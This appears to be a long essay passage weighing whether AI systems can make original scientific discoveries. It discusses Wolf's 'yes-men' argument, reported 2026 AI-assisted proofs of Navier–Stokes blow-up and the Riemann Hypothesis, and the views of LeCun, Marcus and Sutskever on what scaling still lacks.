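Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, made a more modern version of the argument in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had suggested that AI could compress a century of scientific discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf was amazed when he first read this, but when he read it again, much of it seemed "wishful thinking at best", as Slashdot quotes him.

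Wolf argues partly from his own education. He was an excellent student, but when he began a doctorate he found he was a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to invent anything that was not already in a book. He concludes that Newton and Einstein were not simply better versions of a good student, who gives the answer the examiner expects. Great scientists ask questions nobody has thought to ask, often by doubting what everyone else believes.

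In Wolf's view, LLMs are good students. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Great discoveries come from asking new questions.
2. Developers train and test models on questions that already have answers.
3. A model will not acquire an ability that its training does not reward.
4. So present models will not make great discoveries.

He told Fortune in June 2025 that AI companies might be creating a generation of digital "yes-men". He thinks that to do better, an AI would have to question its own training data and develop bold ideas from very little information.

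Wolf rejects the known-method claim, but he does not say that no machine could ever do this. The third step of his argument is doubtful, given Alexander's point that models often improve at skills nobody trained them in. The second step has also become less accurate. A computer can check a mathematical proof even if nobody already knew that the theorem was true, so developers can reward a model for finding an answer that no person has. But Wolf cares most about questions, and no program can check whether a question was worth asking.

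### Whether genius is a separate faculty

Wolf's argument assumes that asking great questions is a different ability from answering hard ones. According to a reply on the website of the technology publisher O'Reilly, he holds the more specific view that LLMs only recombine old ideas and words, and that recombination could not have produced Copernicus's Sun-centred system, Einstein's relativity or the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

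Two of these examples may count against that view. Aristarchus of Samos had already put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC, and Copernicus worked out the idea in mathematical detail. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists had studied for years before Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed in 2012 that they could reprogram it to cut DNA at a chosen place. Both were brilliant discoveries that put old material to a new use. Relativity is a better example for Wolf, because Einstein gave up an idea of time that nearly every physicist took for granted.

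On a rival view, genius consists of ordinary search, knowledge and judgement in an unusual degree. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, held that scientists make discoveries by searching through possibilities with the help of rules of thumb. He and his colleagues wrote a program called BACON, which looked for simple patterns in tables of numbers. From the planets' distances from the Sun, *a*, and the times they take to go round it, *T*, it recovered Kepler's third law:

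$$T^2\propto a^3$$

Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.9 years to complete an orbit. The cube of 5.2 and the square of 11.9 are both about 141.

Simon's critics objected that the researchers had given BACON the two quantities that mattered. Kepler had to work out what to compare, after years of trying other ideas. So BACON shows that a program can find a law once somebody has framed the question well, and Wolf would accept that claim.

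Simultaneous discovery also supports Simon's view. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. If a great discovery depended mainly on a rare faculty, two people would be unlikely to make it independently within a few years of each other. Such cases are easier to explain if the necessary knowledge had become available and several able people were looking.

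Even if genius is a separate faculty, it is a function of the human brain. Only an argument like Penrose's, that mathematical insight is not computable, would imply that no program could have it.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once thought a machine would need a whole mind to reach the highest levels of chess or music. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored with the game. He also thought a program would have to struggle through life and feel joy and loneliness before it could compose like Chopin or Bach.

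IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Around the same time, a program by the composer David Cope imitated Chopin well enough to fool trained musicians, which troubled Hofstadter. LLMs troubled him more. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared humanity would soon be "eclipsed". He had always thought that machines could rival people in principle, but had thought this too distant to worry about.

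Hofstadter had said in advance what a machine would need to play chess or compose music, and machines then did both to a high standard without it. Wolf could be making a similar mistake about science. Hofstadter's change of mind is not evidence that machines can make great discoveries, however, and that same summer he complained in *The Atlantic* that a text GPT-4 had written in his voice was nothing like his own writing.

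### What would count as a test

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed testing originality directly by training a model only on text from before general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, and seeing whether it could find the theory. Wolf suggests a similar test using a recent discovery that the model has not read about. A model that passed either test could not simply have remembered the answer.

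The test would be difficult to run. Much less text survives from before 1915 than developers use to train an LLM today, and a single footnote added later to a scanned book could reveal the answer. The result would also depend on the cut-off date. Einstein published one of his main clues in 1907, when he argued that a person in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration. A model trained on this argument would have less to discover than one trained only on text up to 1904.

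A failure would count against a claim that the model surpassed the best human minds. It would not show that the model was less original than an ordinary professor, because nearly every physicist alive in 1914 would have failed too.

Open problems provide an easier test, since there is no answer to look up. They test only half of what Wolf asks for, because somebody has already posed the question. A solution's value as evidence also depends on how much of it came from people and on who has checked it.

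### From Erdős problems to a result on primes

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many still open, and they have become a popular way to test AI. Some early claims were embarrassing. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed.

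On 30 November 2025 the company Harmonic said that its model Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 in about six hours, and a proof-checking program confirmed the result. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the problem had two versions and that Aristotle solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out an important assumption in two of his three papers on the problem. Without that assumption, the answer followed from a known theorem, which people had overlooked for years. Bloom compared the difficulty to that of a competition problem.

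In December the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, by borrowing techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry. He labelled every paragraph of his paper as the work of a person or an AI and linked to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* says that other mathematicians had not yet reviewed it.

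Announcements like these mostly report successes, so they give little evidence of how often a model fails. Epoch AI has assembled a fixed list of 68 open Erdős problems, which can help because anyone who tests a model on the whole list has to count its failures too.

By August 2026 the results were harder to dismiss as solutions to easy problems. Anthropic released a paper, written by an unreleased version of Claude, that improved a long-standing result about how the prime numbers are distributed. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal for his work on primes, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". His comment bears directly on originality because it credits the model with an idea as well as a correct calculation.

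### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem concerns equations from the nineteenth century that describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

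Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* measures how thick it is, and *f* is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side gives the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI's agents found a blow-up in a fluid subject to a smooth outside force. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describes it as a vortex that spirals ever tighter while it stretches and thins.

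About 10,000 agents took part, running on an unreleased OpenAI model. After about 50 hours they found a blow-up in the Euler equations, a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes equations that leaves out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches. They also used Codex, the company's coding assistant, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on to the others. The successful group had received such guidance. It finished about 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

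The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the agents' output on all the problems, about 300 billion tokens, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million. That is a lot for one theorem, but within the budget of a large research institute.

The agents' originality is harder to judge. OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that it later connected to Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The two had been working on blow-ups in fluids, building on years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa on fluids with an outside force. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the agents' method for Navier–Stokes similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's,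 although their methods for the Euler equations differed. The rumour itself may also have helped, because it suggested that the problem could be solved.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex for part of their work, and say that work may have influenced the agents' output. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Within days, 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter. According to *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026), the letter criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of checking, credit and the sharing of mathematical understanding.

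Quanta Magazine reported in September that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the proof. In November, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* still described the proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted. According to Understanding AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own that month.

### The 722 manuscripts

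By OpenAI's own account, its next release involved much less human guidance. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

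That is about one family for every eleven problems, but it is not a success rate, because a family may answer several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

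Outsiders have not been able to repeat the work. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts, although a group of mathematicians that advises it on such releases had asked AI companies to publish them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that people should treat the claims about single prompts as unverified until OpenAI releases the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group had not endorsed them. The confusion may come from the group's statement that the collection contained solutions to hundreds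 of open questions.

Many of the proofs have Lean versions. The rest are claims until mathematicians check them, which may take months or years. OpenAI accepts that these may contain errors.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge's announcement of 20 November concerned a more famous problem. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a precise statement about how closely the primes follow a simple estimate:

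$$\left|\pi(x)-\int_2^x\frac{dt}{\ln t}\right|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

Here *π(x)* is the number of primes up to *x*, the integral is the estimate, and *C* is a constant. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is only about 130 too high. The hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

Early reports called the proof unverified, but that changed within a day. Alpöge had released 17 million lines of Lean code without an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out the main ways such a proof could mislead. They confirmed that the code compiled and used two independent tools to check that it proved the accepted statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier variant. Two of the programs that then checked the proof's steps have been mathematically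 proven never to accept a false step. The checkers worked from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Alpöge credits Claude with a large share of the ideas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he was combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes, and that Claude then got ahead of him. He singles out Claude's suggestion to chain together about √*X* "theta lifts" when studying the primes up to *X*. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge expected the length of the chain to astonish other mathematicians.

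Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, saw a larger role for Alpöge. In a newspaper report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Some of the credit may belong to another company's model. Alpöge's timeline begins with an argument that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends with the proof less than six weeks later.

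Tao said in March, before anyone had a proof, that the problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof looks original by that standard. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an exposition by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo that links the primes, elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. A simple case shows why this is useful. A whole number that is divisible by 2<sup>20</sup> but smaller than a million must be zero, because 2<sup>20</sup> is more than a million.

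Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem half a century ago. Most great proofs build on earlier ones, so this does not make the argument unoriginal.

Nobody yet fully understands the proof. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand himself. *Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Claude and researchers at Anthropic soon cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and that Rubinstein's 265-page exposition was still incomplete. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute wrote its prize rules before AI could do such work, and so has not decided whether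 to award the prize.

Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, released a 940-page draft of a different proof on the same day, after almost twelve years of work without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, finds it credible and free of major gaps, though Masullo says it is not yet ready to submit. If it holds up, a person working alone reached the same theorem at about the same time. Claude's part in the other proof would be no less original, but the theorem would not be one that only a machine could find.

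Critics of earlier results could say that AI companies had picked famous problems that happened to suit machines. That objection is harder to make about the Riemann Hypothesis, which people had often named in advance as a test. Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that the week before it appeared, they expected one in about 2035.

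### Research without a proof checker

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, some of the apparent insight may have come from the group. The enzymes could still be new to science, but the case is weak evidence of a machine's originality until someone establishes what information Claude had beforehand.

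In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions from two unpublished AI papers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, including programming the experiments. The original authors judged the resulting papers and rejected both. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion. The judges had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. But in an open-ended study, a researcher has to decide which experiments matter and when the evidence is strong enough, without the kind of checker that detects errors in mathematics. The agents seem to have been much better at carrying out research than at this kind of judgement. Poincaré thought such judgement was central to invention, which he described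 as choosing the few useful combinations from countless useless ones.

### Whether proving a conjecture answers Wolf

Wolf could accept every proof of 2026 and keep his main claim, because people had already decided what was worth knowing. Riemann posed his question in 1859, the Clay Institute published its version of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, and OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems behind its manuscripts.

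The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts at first took it for a mistake. The comparison can support either side. The move was original, because no strong human player would have chosen it, but AlphaGo was playing a game that people had invented.

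The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made a similar distinction about science as a whole. He wrote in 1962 that most scientists solve puzzles within a shared framework, and that someone only occasionally replaces the framework. The results of 2026 are puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense, although some of the puzzles were among the hardest anyone had set.

But answering and asking are less separate than they would have to be for Wolf's argument to work. To find a long proof, a mathematician has to ask many smaller questions that nobody has posed, such as which objects to construct and what would follow if they existed. Mathematicians have often invented important concepts while working on an old problem. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" while studying how numbers factorise, and they became part of the foundation of modern algebra. Einstein, too, was partly answering a known question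 when he developed general relativity, because physicists could see that Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with special relativity and several were trying to resolve the conflict.

The results are therefore evidence against the version of the argument that O'Reilly attributes to Wolf, that models can only rearrange old ideas and will never find anything important. If models do only rearrange old ideas, then doing so can settle the most famous problem in mathematics. The results are weaker evidence against the claim that models do not find important new questions.

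Even that claim is too strong if it covers all machines. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti, which produced conjectures about networks of points and lines. One was that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never greater than the largest number of points that have no direct links to one another. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Erdős and other leading mathematicians also thought Graffiti's conjectures were worth working on, though the program was far simpler than an LLM.

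Graffiti's questions were not on the level of Riemann's. The program produced a narrow kind of conjecture, and Fajtlowicz had given it rules for discarding the dull ones. People can usually judge how good a question was only by what comes of it, which can take decades. Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the method of the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions, though the extension relies on three assumptions that others still have to check. If mathematicians build a new field around Claude's chains of theta lifts, it will be hard to argue that the model contributed only an answer.

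## Whether a scientific discovery is still missing

The AI results of 2026 came from methods that companies already had. If those methods need only more chips, more data and refinement to produce a superintelligence, the remaining work is engineering. LeCun, Marcus and Ilya Sutskever doubt that these additions will be enough. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Like Deutsch, all three accept that a machine mind is possible but think an idea is missing, and they disagree about what it is.

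### Altman's claim and the record of scaling

In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI, which TIME quotes, is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Altman thought AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. He described superintelligence as OpenAI's next aim, but did not say the company knew how to build it.

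When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that days earlier Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". The lack of a clear definition makes Altman's 2025 claim hard to check. The claim would look wrong if developers kept scaling for several more years and their models still could not do most jobs without close supervision.

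The best evidence for the known-method claim is how regularly scaling has worked. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors:

$$L = 1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Other researchers have since revised the constants, but the formula's general shape has held up well enough for companies to plan investments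 around it.

Nobody can tell from the formula what a model with a loss of 1.81 will be able to do. The link between predicting text and doing useful work is empirical, and it might weaken. Developers do keep finding ways to lower the loss. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

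The training method has also changed. Until about 2024, scaling mostly meant pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program grades the result, and training makes the steps that led to a good grade more likely. Anyone who claimed in 2022 that pre-training alone would be enough can't count the gains from reinforcement learning as support for that claim. If every new technique counts as a refinement of the old ones, nothing could disprove the claim that the method is already known.

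### Flight and fusion

People sometimes build a machine before they have a theory of it. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl explained the thin layer of air that clings to a wing, and more than a decade later he published his theory of how a real wing produces lift. The Wrights relied on measurements instead. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings in it. They also worked out that a constant engineers had trusted since the eighteenth century was about 50 per cent too high.

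AI developers are in a similar position. They have no theory of why large networks learn as well as they do, but they can measure what works, and not having a theory does not prove that they are missing anything they need. The comparison is weakened, though, by the fact that the Wrights knew they had to increase lift and reduce drag, whereas AI researchers don't agree on what to measure.

By 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the main fusion reactions that power the stars. It took until December 2022 for scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California to get more energy out of a controlled fusion reaction (3.15 megajoules) than their lasers had delivered to the fuel (2.05 megajoules). The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, and no fusion power station exists yet. So even if the science of machine intelligence were complete, the remaining engineering might take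 many decades.

### LeCun on world models

What LLMs lack, according to LeCun, is a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including as a result of the machine's own actions. He proposed a way to build one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A program that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes its effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design instead converts what the machine sees into a shorter numerical description and predicts only that:

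$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=P(s_t,a_t)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* describes the situation at time *t*, *a<sub>t</sub>* is an action, and *P* is a neural network that predicts the next description. To plan, the machine tries different sequences of actions in *P* and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

In 2025 a team at Meta, where LeCun then worked, trained a model of this kind called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of recordings from robots. A robot arm could then use the model to pick up and put down objects in laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The result is promising, although tidying an unfamiliar kitchen would be much harder.

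LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much as developers use to train a large LLM on most of the public text on the internet. But people who are blind from birth receive far less data and grow up just as intelligent, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most.

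There is also some evidence that a network can form a world model by predicting sequences of symbols. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the network mostly chose moves that were legal in the new position. An Othello board is far simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen, and the list of moves determines it completely. Still, the experiment counts against the view that predicting the next symbol can never produce a model of anything.

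LeCun would be wrong if an LLM trained with current methods could control a robot and learn household jobs in an unfamiliar home about as quickly as a teenager does. Even if he is right about physical skill, a superintelligence might not need that skill.

### Marcus on reliability

Marcus has argued since well before LLMs existed that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on unusual ones. He thinks reliable reasoning will require combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

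Small errors matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose that each step has a probability *e* of going wrong. The probability of completing *n* steps without an error is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 1 per cent, an agent completes 100 steps without error about 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun has used this formula to argue that LLMs will inevitably drift away from correct answers. But it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Current models often notice and correct their mistakes, and they can use programs such as proof checkers to detect failed steps. Claude helped to produce a proof of 76,000 lines, which would have been impossible if no errors could be corrected.

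Marcus has drawn attention to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs, one at a time, from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones, even when the researchers gave them the method. Critics of the paper replied that writing out so many moves tests patience more than reasoning, and that the same models could write a short program to solve the puzzle at any size. Both sides have a point, since someone who understands the method should be able to follow it, but most people would slip somewhere in a thousand moves.

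Marcus, quoted in The Week, describes a "Klarna Effect" in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. Newer models are also not always more dependable than the ones they replace. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

Marcus has said what would prove him wrong. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Marcus loses if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

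Even if Marcus is right that LLMs need to be combined with systems that use explicit symbols, a scientific discovery may not be missing. Companies already connect LLMs to calculators, databases and proof checkers, all of which work with explicit symbols. Marcus can fairly describe this as the combination he has been asking for, but his opponents can reply that engineers already knew how to add what was missing.

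### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever's doubts matter especially because he did as much as anyone to make scaling popular. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when almost every company followed the same recipe. He said that text for pre-training is finite and that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field needed new ideas again.

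Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He asks us to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most of us would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks LLMs are like the first, only more so. He also describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

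People may seem to learn faster than LLMs only because evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have shaped us for them, so he infers that people have a better method of learning. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because a student of programming draws on language and abstract thought, which are much older than computers, and on many years of school.

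Sutskever also suspects that emotions help people to learn. He describes a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. In reinforcement learning, a "value function" is an estimate of how well things are going before the final result. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, doesn't have to finish the game to know she has made a mistake. Human emotions may do a similar job. But Sutskever says a value function would only make training more efficient, so it is not the missing discovery.

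Ilya Sutskever has ideas about what is needed but will not reveal them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Outsiders therefore can't examine the ideas, and he has a commercial interest in people believing that they are needed. In an interview, he said that present methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He softened this claim three days after the interview appeared. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his clarification that scaling will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing.

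This later version is harder to refute because progress on benchmarks would not contradict it. A model built with current methods would clearly contradict it if the model could learn an unfamiliar profession from as little practice as a person needs. Sutskever expects such a learner, built by some new method, within 5 to 20 years. He is confident that it can be built because people already learn this way, although he allows that it may be harder if neurons do more computing than scientists think.

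Investors are betting on new research. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 independent AI laboratories founded in two years that had raised $23 billion in total. SSI alone has reportedly raised $8 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent of the laboratories had released a commercial product, so it is too early to say whether the money will lead to any discoveries.

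### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the most concrete candidate for a missing discovery. Sutskever points out that even a human is not an AGI in the usual sense, because nobody starts out knowing how to do every job. He pictures superintelligence as a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a doctor or a programmer. An LLM can read a manual during a conversation and use what it says. But Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* explains that the information is held only in a temporary window of text and disappears when the conversation ends.

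Developers can't just leave training switched on, because networks tend to forget what they learned earlier. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the ability to do the first. The same weights store everything it has learned, so reducing the error on new examples can change weights that the old answers depend on.

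Researchers have found partial remedies. One is to mix old examples in with the new ones. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). They add a penalty for changing important weights, so that training minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The first term is the error on the new task. In the second, *θ<sub>i</sub>* is a weight, *θ<sub>i</sub>\** is its value after the old task, *F<sub>i</sub>* estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A network trained this way learned several Atari games one after another, but played them less well than separate networks did.

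Nobody has shown that such methods would let an LLM learn for years from millions of users without losing old skills or picking up false beliefs. In August 2026, Globes reported rumours that SSI had a model that updates its own weights while it reads, but these remain unconfirmed.

A company may be able to get by without solving continual learning. An agent can keep notes in a file and reread them the next day, and developers can retrain their models every few months on what earlier versions got wrong. Notes work better for facts, such as a customer's address, than for skills, such as playing the violin. If longer notes and more frequent retraining turn out to be enough, continual learning is only an engineering problem.

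### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Some benchmarks directly test whether models can cope with something new. The ARC Prize Foundation released one, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, has long argued that scaling alone does not produce intelligence. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

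When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes information between the model and the test. This is the fair score to compare with the earlier ones.

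On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's temporary store of text. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so much of what looked like a lack of intelligence was a problem with how the software handled the model's notes. This is good evidence that engineers can work around the lack of continual learning, at least in short games. The foundation says it is not claiming that the model is an AGI.

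Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and 43 problems remained in Tier 4. But the revision can't explain most of the gain. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would be only about 9 per cent on the rest.

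These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that present methods had reached their limit in 2025. They count less against Sutskever's claim about learning, because once a game ends, the model retains nothing it worked out while playing.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith argue that we can learn little about intelligence from benchmark scores. They appeal to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions,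 presumably because they had seen them in training.

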